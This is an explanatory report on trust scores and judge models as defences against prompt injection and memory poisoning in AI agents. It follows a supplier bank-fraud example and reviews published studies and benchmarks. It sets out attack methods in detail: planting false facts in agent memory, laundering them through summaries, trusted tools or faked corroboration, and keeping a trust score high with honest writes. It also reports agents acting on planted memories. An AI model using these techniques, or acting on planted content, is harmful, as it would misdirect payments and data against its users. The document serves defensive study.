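# Trust scores and judge models as defences against prompt injection in AI agents, and where they fail

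## How text that an agent reads can turn into an action

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools, such as email, payments or file access, to carry out a user's task. As it works, it reads a lot of text that neither the user nor the developer wrote, such as web pages, emails, documents and the output of other programs. Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow an attacker's aim, and anyone who can get text in front of an agent can attempt it. Developers often try to stop it with trust scores or detectors. A trust score is a number attached to each message or memory and used to decide whether the agent may rely on it. A detector is either a small trained classifier or a general language model prompted to act as a judge, and it assesses the text or the agent's proposed action. How well either defence can work depends on what information is available when it runs, which in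 turn depends on how agents take in text.

### The agent loop

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 78 papers on attacks and defences, breaks an agent's work into six steps. The agent receives a system prompt from its developer and a request from its user. It may fetch documents from a database, and it may reason in writing about what to do next. The model then writes a tool call, the name of a tool and the values to pass to it (for a payment, an account number and an amount). Ordinary software runs the call. The result goes into the agent's context, the running text the model reads before each new step, and the loop starts again.

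The problem is that the model processes the system prompt, the user's request and the tool results as one sequence. Developers put markers between these parts, but no mechanism inside the model reserves authority for the user's request. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) compare this with SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form. Programmers solved that problem by fixing the structure of the database query before inserting the visitor's input. This works because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell commands from data. Natural language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

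In direct prompt injection, the attacker's text arrives in the user's turn, whereas in indirect prompt injection it arrives in content that the agent reads while working. The user can therefore be honest in an indirect attack, and the attacker needs no account on the system. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it against systems including Bing's GPT-4-powered chat. The damage is usually a bad answer when the target is a plain chatbot, but an agent can take a consequential action, which is a tool call with effects outside the conversation, such as making a payment, deleting files or sending data.

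Memory lets text that an agent reads in one session influence it in later ones. A language model retains nothing between sessions on its own, so developers give agents somewhere to save notes. *After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version, a text file that the agent can edit with its ordinary file-writing tool. The surrounding software silently places this file before the system prompt at the start of every session, so whatever the agent wrote there returns as a standing instruction. Other agents keep a database and retrieve only the entries that resemble the current request. Some agents also wake on a timer, every 30 minutes by default in the system that the paper describes, and work through a list of tasks they wrote for themselves, with no user present. In this report, an item is any single piece of text that can influence the agent, whether a message,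 a tool result, a retrieved document or a saved memory. The same words can take several of these forms before they lead to an action.

### A supplier changes its bank details

Suppose an agent handles a company's invoices. It opens a supplier's web page to look something up and finds a notice giving new bank details for future payments. The agent saves the new account number in a note. Weeks later, the user asks it to pay an invoice from that supplier, and the agent recalls the note and sends the money to the new account. If an attacker had altered the page, the money goes to the attacker.

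Nothing in that page looks like an attack. It contains no hidden text and no order to ignore earlier instructions. Suppliers do change banks, and an honest one could publish exactly the same notice. Whether the notice is fraudulent depends on who owns the bank account, and an agent cannot establish that from the notice alone, however carefully it reads.

A false statement would count as a prompt injection under the classification in *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026), even though it commands nothing. One of the classification's nine dimensions separates attacks that change which tools the agent calls from attacks that change only the content, such as a recipient or an amount. The accounts agent calls the tool that the user wanted, but with one value wrong. *The Devil is in the Context* also shows how much the label depends on what the user asked for. Suppose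 a document asks the reader to send the completed report to a certain address. That sentence is material to report if the user asked for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions.

Several tests resemble the supplier case. In a banking scenario in *FORK* (2026), the user asks the agent to read a file of landlord's notices and adjust the rent accordingly. The file contains a genuine increase from 1,100 to 1,200 and, below it, a planted notice with a different recipient and a rent of 1,450. Because the user told the agent to act on this file, a rule against acting on files would break the task. In a *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) case, the agent must flag suspicious invoices, and a planted note explains the mismatched supplier accounts as leftovers of a bank migration so that the agent leaves real findings out of its report.

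*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) shows how text that an agent stores in memory can change what it does later. In the leading example, an attacker emails the agent that a colleague's address has changed, the agent stores this, and a later message meant for the colleague goes to the attacker. The study ran 16 scenarios against five memory systems and four language models, mostly with emails and invitations that stated false facts or made polite requests. The agents saved the planted content about 98% of the time, and the average activation rate, meaning how often the stored item then altered the agent's behaviour, was roughly 60%. These agents had no active defence and used small or inexpensive models, so the activation rate in particular may not carry over to the best models.

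Xu and colleagues provide a check on that by testing larger models and scoring the two stages separately. On 36 tasks in which a memory resurfaces in a later session, GPT-5.4 saved the malicious entry in only 8.3% of cases (three tasks), while Qwen3-235B saved it in 66.7%. The models differed less in how often they acted on an entry once they had saved it. GPT-5.4 acted on every entry it had saved, in each of five later sessions, and across the models the rate did not decline steadily from one session to the next. There is no reason to expect a decline, because the file stays the same and only the chat history resets.

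### Where a defence can decide

Software could step in at four points between the supplier's page and the payment: when the item arrives, when the agent stores it, when the agent retrieves it, and when the agent proposes an action. Different information is available at each point.

A check that runs when an item arrives can use the item's text and the agent's task. It can also use the channel the item came from, if the software records this on receipt rather than inferring it from the text. It cannot know how the agent will use the item later. When the accounts agent opens the supplier's page, for example, nobody has asked it to pay anything. Chang and colleagues describe conditional injections that deliberately exploit this limitation. An instruction in an invoice might apply only if the user later asks for payment, so a request to summarise the invoice does not trigger it. They also point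 to attacks split into several pieces, each harmless alone, which a check that inspects items one by one may miss.

When a note is about to be stored, the check can compare it with what memory already holds. In the supplier case, the new account number contradicts the old one, which is a useful signal, but a genuine change of bank produces the same contradiction. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, adds that a poisoned memory is benign until it activates, so there is nothing to detect while it is being written or lying idle. By this point, the agent has also put the note in its own words. If the software did not record where the information came from, the rewriting may have removed the last trace of the web page. This is the simplest case of laundering, a change that hides an item's untrusted origin while keeping its harmful effect.

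A check at retrieval can also see the current request. It can compare the user's request to pay a supplier with the note about that supplier's account, and it can drop memories that are irrelevant to the request or read like orders. The supplier note easily passes both tests because it is a plain statement and is what someone paying the invoice would want to look up. Attackers can also make a planted memory look relevant. Torres and colleagues describe a procedure for rewording a planted email until it closely resembles the kind of request that should later retrieve it. The check still cannot tell whether the account number is right, and the page may have changed since.

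The last chance to stop the payment comes when the agent proposes it. A check at this point can examine the exact call, including the payee and amount, before any money moves. *StepGuard* (2026), for example, tests its guard model on agents at this point, just before the tool runs. Such a check is well suited to catching a transfer that has nothing to do with the user's request, but not this one, because the user did ask the agent to pay this supplier this amount. The account number itself doesn't show whether it came from the company's own supplier register or a stranger's web page. Earlier steps provide little evidence either. In the rent scenario from *FORK*, the guardrail approves the agent's first two calls, one to read the notices and one to list the scheduled payments, and each is harmless on its own.

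Changing the model that acts on the memories also does little to help. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) reports a test of this for false permissions that models themselves had introduced while writing memories. When two different models acted on the same frozen memories, their rates of unauthorised action differed by at most 0.9 percentage points in each domain. Once a false permission has been stored, a defence has to deal with the stored item.

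A later check therefore has more context about the user's purpose but less about the source of the text, unless somebody kept a record. At all four points, the text cannot show whether the supplier actually changed banks, which is the deciding fact. A careful clerk would find out by calling the supplier on a number already on file.

### Counting successes and mistakes

Two figures describe how an agent performs with a defence in place. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's action. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks or actions that still succeed. Neither means much without the other, because a defence that blocks everything reduces both to zero.

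*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a common test environment that simulates office work, Slack messaging, travel booking and banking. Its first version had 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal. After each run, fixed check functions, rather than a model, inspect the environment's state to determine whether the user's task succeeded and whether the attacker's did.

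Debenedetti and colleagues measure utility with and without attacks, because an injection can disrupt the user's task even when the attacker's goal fails. They also found that the more capable models of the time tended to be easier to attack. Weak models often tried to follow the injected instructions but failed to complete the attacker's task, so a low attack success rate can reflect a lack of ability.

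Detectors need two more terms. A false positive is a clean item or legitimate action that the detector flags; a false negative is an injected item or an attacker's action that it lets through. Many detectors produce a score and block above a threshold, and moving the threshold exchanges one kind of mistake for the other. A false negative is not yet a successful attack, because the agent may still ignore the text. For attacks through memory, Xu and colleagues write the relation as a product:

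attack success rate = P(plant) × P(trigger | plant)

Here P(plant) is the chance that the agent saves the malicious entry, and P(trigger | plant) is the chance that it later acts on the entry if it has saved it. With Qwen3-235B, the agent saved 66.7% of the entries and acted at least once on 79.2% of those, or 52.8% of all entries.

Even a low false positive rate can block many legitimate tasks. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) recommends measuring false positives on the agent's own tool outputs, because error rates on ordinary prose do not predict error rates on tool outputs, and format alone shifts them. It also recommends converting false positives into blocked tasks. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of clean items, an agent reads twenty items per task, and a single flag stops the work, about 18% of legitimate tasks fail (1 − 0.99²⁰), assuming the errors are independent.

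The supplier example shows that a detector that judges only the wording can't avoid both kinds of error, whatever its threshold. It must give the honest notice and the fraudulent one the same score, so it either blocks both and leaves an honest supplier unpaid, or allows both and lets a thief get the money.

### What the attacker can reach

How hard a detector is to fool depends partly on how much of it the attacker can reach. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels of access to the target model:

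- With whitebox access the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which indicate how a change to the input would move the output.
- At the middle level the attacker can submit any text and gets back the model's scores. Against a detector, this means learning that one rewording brought the score from 0.9 down to 0.7, and so that it was a step in the right direction.
- At the lowest level the attacker gets only the final output, such as a reply or a bare "blocked", and has to work by trial and error.

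Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 28 assume that the attacker has less than whitebox access.

An attacker's access to a system is separate from their knowledge of how its defence is designed. One attacker might know that a company's agent has a judge score every note before saving it but never see a score, while another might exchange messages with the agent all day without knowing what defences it has. Nasr and colleagues assume that attackers at every level of access know the system's design, following a convention that cryptographers trace to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. However, terms such as "whitebox" vary in meaning between papers. Louck's "whitebox" attacker uses knowledge of how the defence works to write forged confirmations into the planted text, but doesn't use gradients. A low success rate for that attacker is therefore no evidence of how an attacker with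 the detector's weights would perform.

The fraudster in the supplier example needs very little of either. Altering one web page is enough, and the only feedback is whether the money arrives. Xu and colleagues assume a similar attacker, who plants text in something the agent will read, takes no further part, and cannot access the agent's memory or software.

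## How trust scores are computed

Trust scores usually run from 0 to 1, and software may assign them to an item or to its writer. In the supplier example, a useful score would be low enough to stop the agent from paying based on its own note. Whether the score is that low depends on what it measures. Researchers use "trust" for at least three different things: how harmless or reliable the text seems, how well its writer has behaved in the past, and where the text came from.

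### Content, behaviour and origin

A content score comes from the words alone. The software may search for phrases that are common in attacks, or ask a language model whether the text looks safe and relevant. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, Singh (2026) tried a variant that rates how sure the writer sounds. The system gives each statement a reliability score between 0 and 1. Hedges such as "I think" lower the score, and words such as "confirmed" raise it. When two statements conflict, the system gives more weight to the one it rated more reliable.

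Weighting statements by how confidently they are worded works well among honest people, who tend to sound sure when they have reason to be. Singh built 60 synthetic scenarios in which a fact changes or somebody misstates it. Where confidence matched accuracy, the weighted memory always gave the right current value, while a memory that kept the latest statement averaged 67%. Singh also included scenarios in which the true statement was hedged and the false one confident, and the weighted memory was always wrong in these. An attacker can always create that situation because they choose the wording. False claims that Singh phrased with authority received a mean reliability of 0.96, against 0.25 for hedged ones. Singh wrote both the false claims and the system that rated them, so the result shows that the signal is easy to fake but doesn't measure how often an attacker would succeed against a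 product.

A behaviour score, like a credit rating, tracks one writer across many items, rising after good conduct and falling after bad. The system therefore needs a stable identity for each writer and a way to tell good conduct from bad. The score gives no information about the particular item the agent is reading.

An origin score depends on the channel that delivered the item. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), the memory system assigns a trust level when it stores an item. The user's messages and the system configuration count as internal or privileged, while tool output, web content and anything written by another agent count as untrusted. A program that saves a memory may label it less trusted than itself but never more. Memories at any trust level may be accurate or wrong, because the label doesn't measure accuracy. *MemSentry* (2026) calculates a numerical origin score from whether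 the source is inside the organisation, whether anyone has verified its identity, and whether the channel is intact. An email from an unknown sender scores 0.0, and an outside source with a confirmed identity gets partial trust.

The fraudulent supplier notice shows how far apart these scores can be:

| Score | What the software examines | Result for the fraudulent notice |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The wording of the notice, or of the agent's note | High, because it is a plain and polite statement of new bank details |
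| Behaviour | The record of the agent that saved the note | High, because the accounts agent has saved accurate notes for months |
| Origin | The channel the notice arrived on | Low, because it came from a web page outside the company |

Singh takes the lower of the content and origin scores, so that confident wording cannot raise an item above the limit for its channel. Averaging the content, behaviour and origin scores could hide a low origin score. For example, if content scored 0.9, behaviour 0.95 and origin 0, the average would be about 0.62, which passes a threshold of 0.5.

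A low origin score doesn't prove fraud, since an honest notice on the same page would score low too. The score can also be too high. If the attacker altered the supplier's genuine website, the site would still pass an identity check, and the page would earn partial trust.

### SuperLocalMemory scores the agent that writes

Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, describes a behaviour score in enough detail to work through. SuperLocalMemory is an open-source memory store that runs on the user's own computer and can serve several agents at once. It calculates trust without calling a language model, in five steps:

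1. The system registers each agent that connects and gives it a starting score.
2. It converts the agent's conduct into signals. The good signals are a verified recall (+0.015), consistent writes (+0.01) and a low error rate (+0.02). The bad ones are a contradictory write (−0.02), flagged content (−0.03) and an unusual burst of activity (−0.025).
3. Each signal changes the agent's score according to the update rule below.
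4. When the agent saves a memory, the system stamps the agent's current score on it.
5. If the agent's score falls below 0.3, the system stops it from writing or deleting memories. Users can change this threshold.

The update rule is:

t(i+1) = t(i) + d / (1 + 0.01n)

Here t(i) is the agent's current trust, d is the size of the new signal, and n is the number of signals the agent has already received. The first signal counts in full. After 100 signals the divisor is 2, so each new one counts half. This is meant to keep one odd event from ruining a long record, but it also means that an agent with such a record loses trust more slowly if it starts to misbehave.

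The score on a memory is therefore the score of the agent that saved it. In the supplier example, the accounts agent copies a stranger's claim into its notes, and the claim gets the accounts agent's trust score. The system records which agent created each memory, which protocol that agent used to connect, and every later modification, but not which web page the agent had been reading. Bhardwaj lists this kind of indirect attack among the threats and notes that detecting it requires tracking content that comes from outside, but the system's record goes back only as far as the agent.

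The threshold also affects only future writes and deletions. Bhardwaj acknowledges that trust doesn't yet affect how search results are ranked, so a false memory from an agent that the system has since blocked can be retrieved as easily as any other. An administrator could use the history to find and remove everything that agent wrote. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), a later release, would make this search more reliable because it has a hash-chained audit trail, a log in which later tampering leaves evidence.

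*SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (Bhardwaj, 2026) also uses trust to set how fast memories fade. Low-trust memories fade three times as fast, so if an ordinary memory takes 30 days to fade to half its strength, a low-trust one takes 10. This would clear out notes from agents with bad records sooner. If anything, the supplier note would last longer, because it has a high trust score and frequent use slows fading. Every payment to that supplier would recall the false account number and so help preserve it.

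Louck inaccurately classes SuperLocalMemory as content-trust scoring and tests a stand-in that allows an action if any supporting memory looks benign or if at least two memories state the same value. The stand-in keeps no record of an agent's past conduct, so Louck's results are evidence about content rules and don't measure the score that Bhardwaj published.

### How many bad writes the threshold allows

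The update rule determines how many bad writes an agent can make before the system blocks it. Suppose that every bad write contradicts something in memory, that the system detects each contradiction, and that each penalty is the standard 0.02 before the division. A new agent's score starts at 1.0 and falls to 0.98 after the first bad write. The second lowers it by slightly less, 0.02/1.01. The forty-second lowers it by about 0.014, to 0.296, which is just below the threshold.

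An agent with a good record lasts longer. After 100 good operations, its first bad write costs only 0.01. Bhardwaj doesn't state whether trust can rise above 1, which turns out to matter a lot:

| Agent's position before the bad writes begin | Bad writes needed to fall below 0.3 |
|---|---|
| New, starting at 0.667 | 21 |
| New, starting at 1.0 | 42 |
| After 100 good operations, with trust capped at 1 | 84 |
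| After 100 good operations at +0.01 each, with no cap | About 200 |

Bhardwaj gives two starting values, 1.0 when describing the update rule and 0.667 when evaluating the system. All of the bad writes in the table enter memory, because blocking starts only after the score has fallen below 0.3.

These figures are also based on an attacker who makes only bad writes. A consistent write raises the score by 0.01 and a contradictory one lowers it by 0.02, so two honest writes almost exactly offset one bad write. An agent that followed this pattern would keep its score close to 1 and could go on planting false memories indefinitely. The penalty for bursts of activity would catch an attacker who made the writes quickly, but not one who spread them over several weeks.

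Supplier fraud takes only one write to memory. If memory holds no earlier account number for that supplier, the new one contradicts nothing, so it triggers no bad signal and may even earn the agent a reward for consistency. If memory does hold the old number, the contradiction lowers the accounts agent's trust score by at most 0.02, so in neither case does the score come close to 0.3.

### Testing an agent that turns bad

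Bhardwaj's evaluation uses a different formula from the update rule. It keeps running totals of good evidence, α, and bad evidence, β, and calculates trust as α/(α + β). Each agent starts with α = 2 and β = 1, written Beta(2,1), as though the system had already seen two units of good evidence and one of bad, which gives the starting score of 0.667.

The tests used ten agents and 200 operations per agent. When all ten behaved well, their final trust scores averaged 0.945. When one was malicious from the start, it finished at 0.048 and the others at 0.946. The harder case was a sleeper, which behaved well for 100 operations and then began saving contradictory content. Its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249, which is below the threshold.

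That last figure depends on weights that Bhardwaj doesn't give. If each operation added one unit of evidence, 100 good operations followed by 100 bad ones would leave the sleeper at 102/203, or about 0.50, and the system would never block it. For the sleeper to end at 0.249, a bad operation must count for more than a good one. Working backwards from the two published scores suggests a ratio of nearly four to one. At that ratio, the sleeper would fall below 0.3 after about 77 bad writes, close to the 84 that the update rule gives with a cap.

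The score eventually separates an agent that keeps misbehaving from the rest, provided that something recognises the misbehaviour. However, the results include only trust scores, not an attack success rate, and they don't show how many of the sleeper's memories another agent would have retrieved and acted on in the meantime.

### A composite score for a health-record agent

Scoring each item separately avoids one of these problems, because a good record no longer protects a bad memory. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, with an agent that answers clinicians' questions by writing code to query a patient database. The agent saves questions and solutions in a memory that all staff share, and retrieves a few as worked examples for each new question. The attacker is an ordinary user whose otherwise normal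 question includes a claim that one patient's records have moved to another patient's number. If the agent stores the claim, a colleague who later asks about the first patient may receive the second patient's data.

The defence has two layers. A guard first screens the question and the agent's output, using keyword rules and a language model. A second layer then gives each candidate memory a composite score, meaning one number built from several checks:

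- The guard's assessment supplies a starting score, based on whether the code is safe, whether it is relevant to the question, and whether the answer is correct.
- The software adjusts this score after comparing the answer with the dataset's labels, searching for dangerous code and for wording that redirects one patient to another, and, optionally, running the code again in an isolated environment.
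- The agent stores the memory only if the final score is high enough and no critical check has failed.
- At retrieval, the software lowers each score according to the memory's age. It drops memories that are then below a threshold, and ranks the rest by trust and by similarity to the new question.

One of these checks compares the agent's answers with a file of correct ones. It would be hard to reproduce outside a benchmark because a hospital, for example, doesn't have such a file.

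Time decay lowers a memory's trust score as it ages, on the idea that old information is more likely to be outdated or corrupted. This makes sense for a patient's current medication, but it does much less against an attacker, whose entry is often the newest. Suppose that trust halves every six months and that the company saved the supplier's genuine account number a year ago with a score of 1.0. That number now scores 0.25. A false number saved yesterday at 0.8 still scores about 0.8, so with a threshold of 0.5 the agent keeps only the false number.

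Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues ran the defence twice against a set of 101 attack queries, each time with a different model as both agent and guard.

With GPT-4o-mini, 23 candidate memories reached the scoring layer, which rejected them all, useful entries as well as poisoned ones. Their scores averaged 0.28, and none was above 0.4. The run also provides little evidence on whether the score can recognise attacks, because only two of the 101 attack queries appear among the rejected entries. The guard had probably stopped many of the others earlier.

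With Gemini-2.0-Flash, the trust-scoring layer evaluated 151 candidate memory entries. It rejected 69, with scores between 0.28 and 0.40, and accepted 82, all with the maximum score of 1.0. Of the accepted entries, 54 (about two thirds) were poisoned and 28 were clean. The researchers then simulated retrieval with a threshold of 0.5, which removed none of the accepted entries.

In the Gemini run by Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues, the poisoned and clean entries had identical scores, so no threshold could have separated them. No candidate scored between 0.40 and 1.0, so moving the threshold within that range would have changed nothing. The researchers conclude that the thresholds need careful calibration, but these results suggest a problem that calibration would not fix, at least in this run.

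The attack queries probably passed the checks because they asked for meaningful clinical calculations, and code for such a calculation can be safe and relevant even if the query also makes a false claim about patient numbers. The search for redirecting phrases should have caught such claims, but it evidently missed 54 entries. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues also suspect that the attackers' plausible justifications persuaded the guard model, so the score measured the model's confidence. They suggest checking any claimed change of patient number against a database that nobody can alter through the agent.

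Neither run tested the prediction that time decay would make poisoned memories lose influence as they aged. The first run left no memories to decay, and in the second, every accepted entry still had its full score at the simulated retrieval.

A filter that is too strict can also leave the agent more vulnerable to any poisoned memory that gets past it, because it keeps out clean entries that the agent could retrieve instead. In separate attack tests without this defence, GPT-4o-mini gave the attacker's answer in 62% of cases when memory began empty, but in under 7% when memory already held six legitimate entries, two of them about the targeted patient. The clean entries were more similar to the later question, so the agent usually retrieved them rather than the poisoned ones.

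### Passing scores from one agent to another

In a system of several agents, one may read a web page, another summarise it, and a third make a payment. The agent that pays never sees the page, so it has to decide whether to trust the summary using information sent with the message. *Toward Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Abdel Moaty and Almutairi, 2025) proposes attaching a score to the message.

One design divides incoming text into short spans. A classifier estimates whether each span is an attempt to override the agent's instructions, and a function converts that estimate into a trust score. The software removes or rewrites the spans that look like overrides. It records the remaining scores and the source of each span in a shared ledger, and attaches the source and trust level to messages between agents. Before a model reads a message, a second filter weakens or removes low-trust spans.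 After the model answers, a validator estimates how much those spans influenced the result and triggers a new answer if they contributed too much. Images go through a similar process.

The ledger records where a span came from, but the score depends only on how the classifier rates the text. The supplier's notice contains no attempt to override anything, so it would enter the ledger with high trust. Each later agent could then treat that score as independent assurance, even though it had no new evidence about the bank account.

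Syed and colleagues report that the system detected 94% of injections, compared with 52% for keyword filtering, 61% for checking outputs afterwards, and 66% for safety fine-tuning (extra training to refuse unsafe requests). Its accuracy on harmless tasks was 96%, compared with 94% for a single undefended model. They don't name the test set or give the number of cases, so these percentages are hard to interpret.

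The paper also reports that "trust leakage", the influence of low-trust content on the final output, fell from 0.24 to 0.07. This measure can miss successful injections because the system's own scores define which content is low-trust. If the classifier gives an injected span a high score, the span can control the whole answer without increasing the measured leakage. The design also estimates influence from a model's attention patterns or gradients. Developers can get these from the open models in the prototype, but not from GPT-4o-mini, the other option, because they can access it only through OpenAI's API.

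Including a memory's origin in its trust score can greatly reduce attacks when agents share memories. *Forget to Improve* (2026) studies agents on small devices that keep only their highest-scoring memories and pass some of them to other agents. A score based only on usefulness offered no protection, because poisoned entries looked useful, and attacks on a single agent's memory succeeded about 80% of the time. When the score also included origin, none of these attacks succeeded, whether the attacker planted two entries or fifteen. Attacks that spread between agents succeeded 62% to 64% of the time without origin in the score and about 3% of the time with it. The protection weakened gradually when attackers could forge an entry's origin.

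## How laundering raises a trust score

An attacker does not need to forge an item's origin if the system loses track of it. Laundering causes this loss, as when the accounts agent rewrote the supplier page's claim as its own note. Louck uses this idea to define a weakness called malleability. A trust score is malleable if an attacker can make a change that raises an item's authority without a trusted party's consent. An item's authority is what the agent may do on the basis of that item.

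Louck writes the definition as an inequality. Let D(x) be the authority that a defence gives to an item x, on a scale that rises from untrusted to agent to trusted. The defence is malleable if, for some item x and some laundering step or series of steps τ,

D(τ(x)) > D(x)

If the company phoned the supplier and the supplier confirmed the new account number, the number's authority would also rise. This wouldn't count as laundering, because the confirmation would come from a source the company trusts on this point.

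### Three ways to launder the supplier's notice

Louck describes three channels for laundering in language-model agents. The simplest is the agent's own summary, such as the accounts agent's note, which no longer mentions the web page. Some systems try to keep a derivation link, a record of which earlier item a note came from. If the software has to infer that link by comparing the two texts, a thorough paraphrase can cause it to miss the connection. The attacker doesn't have to arrange the paraphrase, because summarising is part of the agent's job.

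A trusted tool can also repeat the attacker's content. Suppose the company's supplier directory returns the official bank details together with any remarks that staff or agents have added. Once the agent has copied the new number into the remarks, every later search returns it alongside the official details. A system that trusts the directory's output as a whole will then trust the number too, although nobody has verified it.

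The remaining channel is manufactured corroboration, which works on systems that give more weight to a claim when several items agree. The attacker puts the same account number on the web page, in an email and in a PDF invoice. Their agreement would be good evidence if the sources were independent, but the attacker wrote all three.

How much laundering helps an attack depends on the kind of score. The supplier's notice already gets a high content score, so laundering mainly raises its behaviour and origin scores, because the claim now comes from a well-regarded agent or a company tool instead of a stranger's page. Laundering can also raise the content score when a page openly orders the agent to send money. That page may score low, but the agent's summary of it may score high, since it might record only that payments to this supplier go to a certain account.

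### Why content-based scores are unsound

A defence is unsound if it can approve even one action that it is supposed to stop. Louck argues that this is true of every defence that relies on content or on breakable derivation links:

1. The defence's verdict depends only on an item's content, or on a derivation link that rewriting can break.
2. Some rewriting open to the attacker keeps the item's harmful effect and makes its content, or its link, look like that of a benign item.
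3. The defence therefore gives the rewritten item more authority than the original, although no trusted party has agreed to this, and the agent can act on it.

The first premise only limits which defences the argument covers, and strictly speaking, SuperLocalMemory's behaviour score isn't one of them. That score is still malleable by Louck's definition, because a stranger's claim gets the accounts agent's score once the agent summarises it.

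Louck checked the argument with a computer model of an agent's memory, written in TLA+, a language that describes a system as states and the steps between them. The model has three memory slots and at most two sessions. A program called TLC checks every state the model can reach, and it found a three-step violation in which the agent stores an untrusted item, paraphrases it and acts on it. The model's small size doesn't weaken this result, because one counterexample is enough and extra memory slots would not remove it.

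In the model, a paraphrase can freely change an item's content and its derivation link, so the second premise holds by construction. The computer check therefore shows only that the conclusion follows from the premises. It doesn't establish whether a real agent's summary keeps the harmful effect or whether a real judge then accepts it, which has to be tested empirically. The argument also doesn't show how often a defence fails, since one that fails once in a million attempts is as unsound as one that fails every time.

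Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, prove a related result that does limit the rate. They consider any software that decides from text alone whether to permit an action, with no record of who wrote which part. Let p(L) be the probability that it permits an action based on a legitimate record, and p(A) the probability that it permits one based on an attacker's imitation. Then

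p(L) − p(A) ≤ TV

Here TV is the total variation distance, a measure from 0 to 1 of how different the text tends to be in the two cases. If the distance is 0.2, software that permits 95% of the actions based on legitimate records must permit at least 75% of those based on imitations. In the supplier example, the distance is zero because the honest and fraudulent notices have the same wording. The proof requires no assumption about rewriting, but it constrains a defence only to the extent that the attacker can imitate a legitimate record.

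### Louck's benchmark

Louck tested the prediction on eight models from six companies, including GPT-5-chat, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all older than the leading models of late 2026. The scenarios cover 12 fields, such as finance, payroll and healthcare, and five kinds of consequential action, such as making payments, changing settings and sending data. Louck ran each model 24 times on the direct attack, in which the planted item reaches memory unlaundered, and 24 times on each laundering channel, for a total of 192 runs per channel.

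With no defence, the direct attack succeeded 84% of the time. Attacks through the agent's summary succeeded 74% of the time, those through a trusted tool 68%, and those through manufactured corroboration 61%. The average for the three laundering channels is 68%. Louck also measured two kinds of legitimate action, to check that a defence didn't succeed by blocking everything:

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeed | Laundered attacks that succeed | Legitimate actions allowed, with trusted confirmation | Legitimate actions allowed on an untrusted source alone |
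|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust score | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Derivation tracking | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Information-flow baseline | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |

The trust score stopped every direct attack, but laundered attacks succeeded as often as they did with no defence. Derivation tracking stopped all of the corroboration attacks, in which planted items agree with each other, because those items still have their links to outside sources. It did not stop the other two kinds of laundered attack, which succeeded 74% and 68% of the time, so the average success rate across the three kinds was 47%. Louck's defence, which decides by origin, stopped all the attacks.

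### What the 68% measures

The defences in the table are fixed rules that Louck wrote to represent classes of system. The trust rule, Louck's stand-in for SuperLocalMemory, requires only one benign-looking item or two that agree. Laundered items in the benchmark meet one of these conditions, so the rule lets them through, and the attack succeeds whenever an undefended agent would have carried it out. The 68% therefore measures how readily these eight models act on planted memories, not how often a real scorer would accept one. A real judge that Louck tested separately stopped some laundered attacks. Louck reports that the theory correctly predicts which defence fails on which channel, but this is to be expected with fixed rules like these.

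The trust rule is also lenient, because one benign-looking item is enough to satisfy it even when another looks malicious. It counts repetition as confirmation, which a designer who expected attackers would probably not do. If the planted items look suspicious individually, no longer counting repetition would stop the corroboration attacks and bring the average down to about 47%. It would not help against a memory that the agent has reworded into an ordinary note.

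The information-flow baseline provides even less evidence. Information-flow control attaches trust labels to data and restricts what the system can do with low-trust data. *CaMeL*, a well-known example, protects a single session. Louck's stand-in for it assumes that long-term memory is clean, so anything the agent retrieves from it carries no warning label, and the results are the same as with no defence. Fei and colleagues tested *CaMeL* itself in a single session where the software had condensed the earlier conversation, and the attacker's action went through in 3 of 36 banking runs. Their test did not cover memory that lasts across sessions, but it is a reason not to read Louck's 68% as a result for *CaMeL*.

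The version of derivation tracking in the table permits an action when a link is inconclusive. For a fairer test, Louck compared it on three models with a stricter version that refuses. The success rate of attacks through the agent's own summaries fell from 78% to zero. Attacks through a trusted tool still succeeded 74% of the time, because the link from the tool to its output is genuine. The stricter version also blocked every legitimate action whose derivation was unclear.

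The number of runs may overstate how much evidence there is. Of the 32 success rates that Louck gives for undefended agents, one for each combination of model and attack type, 19 are 67%, or 16 of 24 runs. Independent cases would rarely agree so closely. The most likely explanation is that Louck repeated a few scenarios several times and usually got the same outcome. For example, three scenarios run eight times each would give 67% if the attack always succeeded in two of them and always failed in the third. If Louck did repeat scenarios this way, 192 runs contain much less information than 192 separate cases would, and confidence intervals based on the number of runs are too narrow.

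The paper is a single-author preprint with no known replication. *Long-Term Memory Authority Laundering*, an entry in the software company Promptfoo's catalogue of language-model vulnerabilities, confirms that the benchmark's code is public. Promptfoo did not rerun the benchmark, and the entry documents no independent reproduction. However, other researchers have tested parts of the claim with their own experiments, several of which use real models to rewrite or judge the text.

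### Summaries that change the source

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest test of the summary channel. A language model condenses outside content into a memory. In a later task, the agent retrieves that memory and may take a high-risk action because of it. In one example, a web page suggests resuming a workflow, and the saved memory describes that workflow as the user's own.

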